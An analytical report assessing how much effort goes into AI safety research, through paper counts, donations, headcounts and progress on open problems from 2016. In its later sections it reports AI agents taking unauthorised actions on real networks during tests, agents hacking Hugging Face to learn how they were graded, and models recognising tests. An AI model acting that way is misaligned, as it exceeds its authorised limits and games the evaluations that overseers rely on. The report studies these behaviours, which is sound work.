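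The middle estimate is based on a guess that half of the mixed group is relevant, and nobody seems to have a good way to check that guess. The tracker's creators wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were poor at this and that even human judgements could contradict each other.

Topic labels are also uncertain. The four topics behind the earlier minimum of 28 papers (1.3% of the class) contain 101 papers (4.3%) in the tracker. The tracker includes 2026, when such work may have become more common, but some papers also fit more than one topic. For instance, a study of how to trick models into giving advice on bioweapons could count as red-teaming or biological risk.

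The growth looks real even on the strictest assumption, under which about 150 papers in 2025 would be relevant. That is more than four times the number of safety papers of any kind in 2020.

### Where the attention goes

Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's safety class, with 35% of the papers, followed by red-teaming with 19% and alignment training with 18%. Across ten conferences over six years, Silva counted three papers on model organisms, two on control and one on biological risk. These counts are a poor measure of how many people work on such topics, because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which Silva didn't count. Researchers may also hold back work on biological risk that could help an attacker.

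The mix of safety papers has changed quickly. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The topic's share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% as the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282, and Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". Neglectedness depends on how much work people do on a problem, so a falling share doesn't by itself mean that a topic has become more neglected.

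Reviews with broader definitions find different priorities. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examined 383 papers published up to November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour. That smallest group includes some questions closer to catastrophic risk, such as how to build a system that lets people correct it, or what happens when a system can rewrite its own code.

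Companies also leave some subjects largely to others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five AI companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. After dividing credit between co-authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery, persuasion and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

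They found these papers by searching for keywords, so they probably missed some. The gaps they list also differ in how much they matter here. Persuasion and reward hacking could well contribute to a loss of control over AI, but it is hard to see how copyright would. Universities don't always fill the gaps either. Among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only ten on how AI affects people's thinking or mental health.

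Most of the growth comes from authors with no known link to the organisations that built the field. The tracker's developers searched the full text of safety papers for affiliations with, or acknowledgements of, listed safety organisations, training programmes, funders and AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one, or 16%. Papers without a link therefore account for about 85% of the increase. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change this finding.

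Dedicated organisations and their grantees publish about 30 times as many conference papers as in 2019, but a measure of neglect that counts only their staff and grantees would still miss most of the people who now write safety papers. However, some of the newcomers may be doing research they would have done anyway.

### What can distort the counts

Researchers have an incentive to call their work "safety" once the label becomes popular. The *TAI safety bibliographic database*, which lists research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, tries to exclude such work. One of its compilers called papers by the safety researcher Hendrycks "very borderline" because the compiler thought people would have written them even if nobody had been motivated by transformative AI safety. The compiler didn't doubt the papers' quality.

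This test is useful for tracing the safety movement's influence, but it can mislead as a measure of neglect. If a company develops a good defence against jailbreaks to protect its sales, there is less left for everyone else to do. Counting relabelled work exaggerates growth, because the same research was already going on under another name.

Relabelled ethics research probably explains little of the rise. If it explained most of the rise, ethics' share of accepted papers should have fallen as safety grew, but it stayed between 5% and 7% throughout the period Silva covers. Relabelling of robustness or general machine learning research is harder to rule out, because those areas are so much larger than safety that they could lose hundreds of papers without a noticeable drop.

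*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general capabilities. Companies and researchers could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

The newer counts try to account for this. ETO is less likely to include articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value. Silva excludes general improvements in reliability from the safety class, citing Ren and colleagues. But 94% of the papers that remain in that class rely on automated metrics, and only about 1% study people. Some automated metrics, such as how often an attack succeeds, don't necessarily improve with capability, so at most 94% of these papers could have this problem.

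Counts can also be too low, because companies don't publish everything they do. If a company doubled its safety team but stopped publishing, a paper count would show a decline. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the public output of the institutions they studied fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons or putting more effort into products.

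Even published company work is easy to miss. OpenAlex, the open database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. Their data also lacked a usable record for an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a similar survey, used a language model to sort papers into categories, with corrections made by hand. A reader still reported that it had missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

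AI tools are reducing the work needed to write a paper, which makes paper counts a weaker measure of research effort. Silva, for example, discloses using Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, plan the structure of sections, edit text and help review code. Peer review hasn't kept the number of published papers down, because acceptance rates at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS stayed between 20% and 30% as submissions grew. A topic's share of all papers is a better measure than its raw count if AI speeds up work on every topic equally. It may not, since a jailbreak study that runs entirely on computers is easier to automate than one that needs human volunteers.

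Counting papers also gives every result equal weight, however solid it is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot check of ten papers on alignment and related topics. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none had independent verification. Ten papers judged by one person can't establish a rate for the field. But if independent verification is similarly rare elsewhere, the number of findings that other researchers can safely build on has grown much less than the number of papers.

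## How much money and how many people does the field have?

A count of papers gives only a rough idea of effort, because one safety paper might take a student three months and another might take a large team two years. Budgets and staff numbers come closer to the record of past effort needed to model diminishing returns. Donations are the best-documented part of the field's funding. AI companies may well spend more than all donors combined, but outsiders know very little about how much they spend.

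### Donations since 2015

The Future of Life Institute's first grants totaled about $7 million in 2015, and in 2016 the field's total funding was still well under $10 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million in 2017. An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate for 2019 was about $40 million, counting only effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

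The $400 million figure comes from Coefficient itself, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. But the grants on Coefficient's website add up to about the same amount, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant-seekers published by the funding platform Manifund. The bulletin also has figures for other funders, though many are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
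|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Its own plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Twice the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess at AI's share of $1 billion for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess |
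| Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $6M | $30M | Mixed |
| Total | $541M | $1,780M | |

The totals omit two smaller funds that together give roughly $13 million a year. They also count some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

Donations therefore grew about sixtyfold between 2017 and 2025, or 67% a year, and could more than triple in 2026. The growth estimate compares figures from different people who used different definitions, and the 2026 projection depends on plans that may slip. Coefficient's grantmakers routinely say that staff shortages limit how much they give, and Longview's figure assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first.

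Some of the money also goes to problems other than catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI covers biosecurity and model safety, but also AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare. On the other hand, the bulletin leaves out any grants that Coefficient hasn't made public.

Even the 2026 figure is small compared with what some other causes receive. Coefficient Giving notes that philanthropists spent about $9 billion to $15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023. That is 17 to 28 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025, and 5 to 8 times what they are expected to give in 2026.

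### Grants, promises and forecasts

A grant can pay for several years of work. In 2021 Coefficient gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, $11 million to spend over five years. A chart of grants by year shows all of it in 2021, although the center would spend about $2 million a year until 2026. In a growing field, the total granted in a year is therefore higher than the total spent that year.

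The largest recent example is a $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. The grant is almost 18 times what all donors gave the field in 2017. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), it was announced in July, a month after Resolution launched, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

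Not all of that money is certain to arrive. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, which would be counted twice if those groups' funding were added separately. Coefficient's $1 billion plan for 2026 presumably includes the $160 million grant, so adding the two would also double-count it.

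Totals based on recipients' reports have the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that the research nonprofit FAR.AI received in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The three named funders are already in the table.

Governments also contribute some money. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a fund for outside researchers with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). AISI's later *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million, or roughly $35 million. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, so not all of it is public money. Governments also spend money outside the fund, because institutes like AISI employ researchers directly.

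The forecasts are far larger than any of these sums. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once Anthropic and OpenAI are both on the stock market. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading.

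These forecasts cover all charitable causes. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI safety could receive close to $5 billion a year, or 5% to 14% of Ransohoff's range. If the share were 1%, the field would get $370 million to $1 billion a year, less than donors already expect to give in 2026. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth*, a set of regularly updated forecasts, warns that announced commitments may include computing credits, technical help and multi-year plans, as well as cash.

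| Kind of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Given, 2017 | About $9M | All donors |
| Given, 2025 | About $540M | Main donors |
| Planned or expected, 2026 | About $1.8B | Main donors |
| Committed, July 2026 | $108M, plus up to $52M | Resolution, probably within the line above |
| Forecast for later years | $37–100B a year | All causes, from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation |

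### Why the totals differ

Some of those who have tried hardest to add up this money are critics of the field. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of their funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

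Weiss-Blatt's total rose from over $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.879 billion on her map by October 2026. The $1.8 billion that donors expected to give during 2026 would be enough to explain the rise, but adding more organisations or more of their past grants to the map would also have raised the total.

Manifund, whose staff support the field, reached a total within about 3% of the previous one. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, given by over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients since 2003. Both totals probably rely on many of the same public grant records, so they may share the same errors. Manifund's *Trace* also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the figures for funders that don't report their grants are guesses.

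80,000 Hours estimates that donors had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, which is best read as an upper limit. Coefficient had given just over $6 billion to all causes, and more than half of that went to causes other than AI safety, so it gave at most about $3 billion to AI safety. Coefficient also supplied well over half of the field's donations up to 2024. If its share was 60%, donors gave at most about $5 billion altogether. They may have given much less, because the share of Coefficient's money that went to other causes could be 55% or 80%.

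A much higher figure comes from the Bull Moose Project, another critic. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on the group's report, which says that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and that donors have publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The first number is suspiciously close to Coefficient's total giving to all causes, including global health. The second matches the value of the Anthropic founders' pledge, which covers charity of every kind, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion.

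So the main critic and the main supporters disagree less about the amount of money than about what it bought. Weiss-Blatt studies groups that lobby for strict rules or a pause, and treats them as one network with a few backers. Measuring neglect requires knowing how much of the money pays for research, which none of the three totals shows.

Much of the money is also very recent. If donors had made half of their expected 2026 donations by the end of June, they gave about $1.4 billion in the 18 months up to then, which is half of the total in Trace. Recipients have had little time to turn that money into results.

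### How much depends on a few donors

Coefficient supplied 74% of the donations in Manifund's figures for 2025. Its share should fall to 56% in 2026 as Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expand, but the three largest funders would still provide 90% of the money, about the same as in 2025. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient in 2025 (234 compared with 226), but they were worth only 1.5% as much.

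Several of the funders also depend on the same donors. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz and Tallinn are both backing the new Lightcone Commons. Coefficient says it is glad that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently.

One funder's decisions can therefore change the field's total unusually easily. If Coefficient had halved its giving in 2025, donations to the field would have been 37% lower. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has withdrawn funding before, when it stopped funding some of the causes that Coefficient supported within its larger programmes.

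The newer donors bring a different risk because much of their wealth is in AI company shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too. Claude had estimated a 10% chance of such a crash, and one commenter on a draft thought it was at least that likely. Another replied that a crash might not matter much, since safety funding could be worth less if AI had stalled.

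Stan also points to a conflict of interest. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If future grants depend on AI companies' share prices, outside scrutiny of those companies will be best funded when their shares are doing well.

### How many people work on it

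The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed every organisation he knew of and its founding date. He then looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on AI safety at each one.

In 2022 he estimated that the field had 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimate was about 600 technical and 500 other FTEs, or 1,100 in total. Fitting a curve to his data from 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21% a year in technical staff and about 30% a year in other staff.

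The rise from 400 to 1,100 would mean growth of 40% a year, much faster than either of those rates, so part of it must come from better coverage. If non-technical staff grew by 30% a year, there were about 230 of them in 2022 and the first survey missed more than half. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300, which is some independent evidence of rapid growth, but people can add that label without changing what they work on.

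Readers found several problems with McAleese's data. One who had been in the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then working on what they would have called existential risk from AI, while the data showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. He had assumed that each organisation always had as many staff as it has today, so his data include Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when the company was founded.

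This error makes the field's growth look slower than it was. The 2025 data imply just over 100 technical researchers in 2016, so reaching 604 by 2025 would have required growth of about 21% a year. In a 2022 survey, McAleese assumed that organisations started small and estimated fewer than 50 researchers in 2016. Starting from 50, growth would have been about 32% a year.

Another reader noticed that each new survey had raised the estimates for earlier years. If people are usually in the field for some time before McAleese finds them, today's count is also too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%. That would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. This correction may be too large, because part of the upward revision comes from the change in method rather than from newly discovered people. McAleese's old model did underestimate, though, predicting 484 technical researchers for 2025, about 20%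 fewer than he found.

The list also includes people whose work has little to do with catastrophe. The European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry with 50 FTEs, oversees rules on many other kinds of harm. Together with AISI, which has 75 FTEs across both lists, it accounts for over a tenth of the total.

Funding offers a way to check the headcount. Without staff at AI companies and government bodies, McAleese's count of 1,100 falls to about 850. Donors gave $541 million in 2025, or more than $600,000 per person, which is high for nonprofits and universities. Some of that money was for later years, and some paid for computing, events and training programmes. But at $250,000 per person, it could have supported about 2,200 people, so McAleese's count is probably too low.

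Estimates of several thousand people usually rely on a broader definition of the field. ETO's latest figures imply roughly 9,400 articles a year on AI safety, including robustness and bias. If each article took half a researcher-year in total, they would account for 4,700 FTEs. Under the same assumption, the papers in Silva's narrower class at ten conferences in 2025 would account for about 640 FTEs. Many of these researchers wouldn't be on McAleese's list, because most recent safety papers come from authors with no known link to the field's own organisations. So 1,100 is a reasonable minimum for people in dedicated organisations, and several thousand is plausible for everyone who does related research.

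### What AI companies spend

McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, who together make up only 15% of his technical total. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese had based these estimates partly on research agendas and published work, and had tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that the numbers could be too low, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

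Staff numbers are also a poor guide to computing costs. A company's researchers can test ideas on its most capable models, using chips bought mainly for other purposes. Resolution describes an "enormous difference in capital" between nonprofits and the leading AI companies, and plans to spend part of its grant on chips and the use of AI models. If a donor pays for an experiment's computing, the cost appears in the funding figures, but if a company's safety team runs the same experiment in-house, the cost is hidden in a general research budget.

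A few invented but not absurd numbers show how much this matters:

| Assumption | Staff | Cost per person, with computing | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count, pay only | 90 | $1M | $90M |
| Twice as many staff, with computing | 180 | $2M | $360M |
| Also staff who make products safer | 1,000 | $2M | $2B |

The lowest figure is a sixth of what donors gave in 2025, and the highest is nearly four times what they gave. Donors provide most of the field's money if the lowest figure is right, but only a small part if the highest is right.

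Much of the uncertainty concerns work that serves both safety and products. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse to help with weapons makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company spends $100 million on this training and would have spent $95 million for commercial reasons alone. An analyst measuring total work on the problem should count the full $100 million, provided the work helps prevent catastrophe, but the company spent only $5 million of it because of concern about the risk.

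Parts of the field can be neglected even when AI companies have large safety budgets. A company with commercial motives can spend a great deal on refusals and reliability while spending almost nothing on problems that don't yet trouble its customers.

### Growth compared with capability research

A field can grow quickly and still fall behind the technology it studies. One of McAleese's readers compared his 21% annual growth figure with data on capability research and concluded that the number of capability staff was growing by about 30% to 40% a year.

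At 21% a year, safety staff grow tenfold in about 12 years. Capability staff growing at 35% a year would grow nearly 38-fold in that time, so a starting ratio of one safety researcher to 100 capability researchers would become one to 375. If capability staff grew at 30% a year, the ratio would become one to 238, and at 40%, one to 582.

Correcting the early headcounts weakens this conclusion. If technical safety staff have grown by 32% a year, they would take a little over eight years to grow tenfold at that rate. Capability staff growing by 35% a year would increase about twelvefold in that time, so safety's share of researchers would fall from one in 100 to one in 120. If capability staff grew by 30% a year instead, safety's share would rise. The available headcounts are too rough to show which is happening.

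A falling share wouldn't by itself make safety research more neglected, since its total resources would still be growing. But faster capability progress can leave researchers less time and give them new kinds of systems to understand. A falling share is therefore a warning that the problem may be growing faster than the effort to solve it, which is why some people propose target shares for safety.

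Capability spending in recent years has been less than 10,000 times safety spending, the ratio people often cite, if safety includes everything donors pay for. Donations were $541 million in 2025, so that ratio would have required $5.4 trillion in capability spending. For 2026 it would require nearly $18 trillion. Even if companies spent $1 trillion on capability in 2026, the ratio to expected donations would be about 560 to 1. Counting only half of the donations, to leave out policy and advocacy, would make it about 1,100 to 1. Adding the companies' own safety spending would lower it further.

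The 10,000-to-1 ratio doesn't fit the headcounts either. With McAleese's count of 604 technical safety researchers, there would have to be about six million capability researchers. The ratio could have been closer in 2017, when donations were $9 million, but capability spending would have had to be $90 billion, which also seems too high for the time. The ratio might still hold for a very small part of the field, such as a topic that gets $20 million a year, compared with $200 billion for capability.

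The ratio depends just as much on what counts as capability spending. AI companies spend large sums on data centres used to answer customers' questions, and counting all of this as capability research would inflate the ratio. Anyone reporting the ratio honestly would give the year, state whether safety spending includes work inside companies, and separate research spending from the cost of running products.

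### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts are useful partly because a year of one researcher's work is worth roughly the same from one year to the next. That stops being true once AI systems can do research. Resolution said in its 2026 launch announcement that it was "investing heavily in automation" to speed up its alignment work. Its founders think the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and they plan to combine a strong group of researchers with large amounts of computing power.

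Suppose a typical researcher spends 60% of their time writing code and running experiments, and AI takes over all of it. The researcher can then do two and a half times as many projects, provided that AI does this work well and needs little supervision. McAleese's 600 technical researchers would do the work of 1,500 without anyone new entering the field. If AI took over work that fills 90% of their time, they could do the work of 6,000. Progress would then depend mainly on how fast researchers could choose good questions and check the answers.

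The effect is probably already uneven across teams. A ten-person team with $20 million worth of computing may now get more done than a team of 50 with almost none, but a headcount would rank the second team as five times larger. Headcounts are also harder to compare over time, because 1,100 people in 2026 could do much more research than 1,100 did in 2022.

Capability researchers have the same tools, and those at the leading companies can use new models before anyone else. In early November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic had written in its filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current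 ones.

If AI doubles the output of both safety and capability researchers, safety researchers will get twice as much done by any given date, but they will gain nothing relative to capability researchers, and the deadline for their work may arrive sooner. If capability work is easier to automate, for example because a benchmark score immediately shows whether a change has helped, safety research could fall behind even while its headcount grows faster.

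Spending captures some of what headcounts miss, since organisations have to pay for the AI systems they use. But the amount of work a dollar of computing buys changes quickly as models improve, so spending isn't a consistent measure of effort across years either. A useful record for 2026 would list the number of researchers, spending on staff and spending on computing separately, and note how much of its work each organisation has automated.

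## Are the field's open problems being closed?

Papers, money and staff measure effort, but a field could have plenty of each while its main questions stay unanswered. A more direct sign that a field has had enough attention would be that researchers have settled most of their original questions and are finding few new ones.

### How to score a list of problems

A fair test would start with a dated list of problems, each with a statement of what would count as solving it. Some years later, judges who neither wrote the list nor did the research would score every entry. They would also count the important problems that had come up since.

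Without a fixed list of problems, people tend to remember the ones somebody solved and forget the others. If they don't write the tests for success in advance, they can loosen them afterwards. Counting only closures can also mislead, because researchers find new problems too. Suppose a list from 2020 has 20 problems, and by 2026 researchers have closed 8 of them and found 15 new ones. They have closed 40% of the list, but 27 problems are now open instead of 20. That could mean the danger is growing, or only that people understand it better, so the judges should report closures and additions separately.

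The score also depends on how finely a list divides the field. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) contains 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Researchers could answer 20 of the questions, up to a tenth of the total, without resolving any of the 18 challenges.

Anthropic has met most of these conditions for one problem, finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an in-house method that found them at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds have taken part. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system,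 compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that ran from April to September 2026, and completed the goal on 6 October.

Anthropic appears to have judged the result itself, so the result lacked independent scoring. Meeting the goal also doesn't mean jailbreaks are solved. A better way of finding vulnerabilities will at first lengthen the list of known ones.

### A decade of lists

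The best-known list of open problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), has five entries: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift (a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it later operates in). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) covers four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider systems around AI.

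Newer lists are often more specialised. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers attempts to work out the mechanisms inside neural networks. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a conference in April 2025, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts about how to estimate the harm that advanced AI might do to society. It compares two leading methods, one built on scenarios and the other on networks of conditional probabilities, and lists open questions, including some about the structure, scope and validation of such models.

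Most of these lists were meant to guide research, not to measure its progress later. Many entries name a topic, such as "monitoring" or "validation", instead of a task, so nobody could say on what date they had been solved. The lists also overlap. Robustness to distributional shift was an entry in 2016 and part of a broader area in 2021, so counting it as new in 2021 would exaggerate how fast the field is discovering problems.

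In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) give a rough snapshot of the field's progress. They surveyed research published up to 2019 and concluded that most of the technical issues were still open. They noted that researchers hadn't agreed on what an explanation of a model's behaviour is, and that no defence worked against every adversarial attack. They also expected reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift to attract much more work.

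### Four problems from 2016

The 2016 paper illustrates its problems with a cleaning or household robot, which makes it easier to see what has changed.

**Side effects.** A robot told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase in its path, because nobody mentioned the vase. The question was how to prevent such damage without listing everything the robot must leave alone. One of the paper's suggestions was to penalise an agent for changing its environment. Researchers later showed that such penalties could work in simple simulated worlds.

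Today's AI agents work mainly on computers, so the question is now whether they stay within what people have authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

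The 21% rate comes from an unusual setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other uses. The search found four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, all already known to the company, and no others as serious. In many of the transcripts the model had no way to reach the internet, so the search doesn't yield a meaningful rate either. In all four cases, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model with false information about its surroundings is a harder case than a robot that can see the vase, so the problem is best marked as reframed.

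**Reward hacking.** In a hypothetical example from a decade ago, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could shut its eyes. The same problem has since occurred in much more capable systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

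Researchers have made some progress. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a training method that reduced models' hidden rule-breaking in tests about thirtyfold but didn't eliminate it. Success in tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the safety benchmarks. Reward hacking is therefore still an open problem, in nearly the same form as in 2016.

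**Safe exploration.** A robot that learns by trial and error should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Juric and colleagues mentioned overriding an agent's dangerous actions and confining it to a virtual machine as possible approaches. Developers now rely heavily on confinement. An agent can delete every file on a virtual machine without doing harm, so it doesn't need to know in advance which mistakes to avoid.

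This works only as long as the containment holds. The incidents above show that it sometimes fails, and AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. After the wave of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing trial-and-error training to improve safety, according to Cotra. Safe exploration is partly solved, though developers have mostly learned how to contain unsafe exploration.

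**Distributional shift.** A cleaning robot's habits that are fine in an office could be dangerous in a factory, and the robot may not detect that its surroundings have changed. Models trained on a large share of the internet cope with many more settings than the systems of 2016, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that they still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

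They also report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which reframes another open problem. In 2016 researchers wanted systems to notice when their surroundings were unfamiliar, but now a model that notices too much might behave well only while someone is testing it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

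| Problem | Example from 2016 | State in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A robot knocks over a vase in its path | Agents sometimes take unauthorised actions on real networks | Reframed |
| Reward hacking | A robot shuts its eyes to avoid seeing mess | Agents hack a company to learn how they are being graded | Open |
| Safe exploration | A robot puts a wet mop in a socket | Simulated environments contain most mistakes but sometimes leak | Partly solved |
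| Distributional shift | Office habits are unsafe in a factory | Models handle more settings but can often recognise a test | Reframed |

Other judges could defend different verdicts. For example, someone who thinks the unauthorised actions are just the vase problem on a network would call side effects open. Relying on incidents also biases the scoring towards failure, because people rarely report a harmful action that a model avoided. But it would be hard to argue that any of the four is solved.

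We can't tell whether the field is neglected from a list with few closed problems. We would expect such a list if too few people had worked on the problems, but also if the problems were so hard that ten times as many people would have made little difference.

### Low risk, and the reason for it

Another way to look for results is to ask how dangerous current models are and what limits the risk. Risk could be low because models lack the ability to do great harm, because safeguards would stop them, or because training has given them acceptable goals. Only the last two would be achievements of safety research.

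Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a long structured argument about the danger from the company's own models. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company nevertheless raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

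Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

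METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR couldn't check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions.

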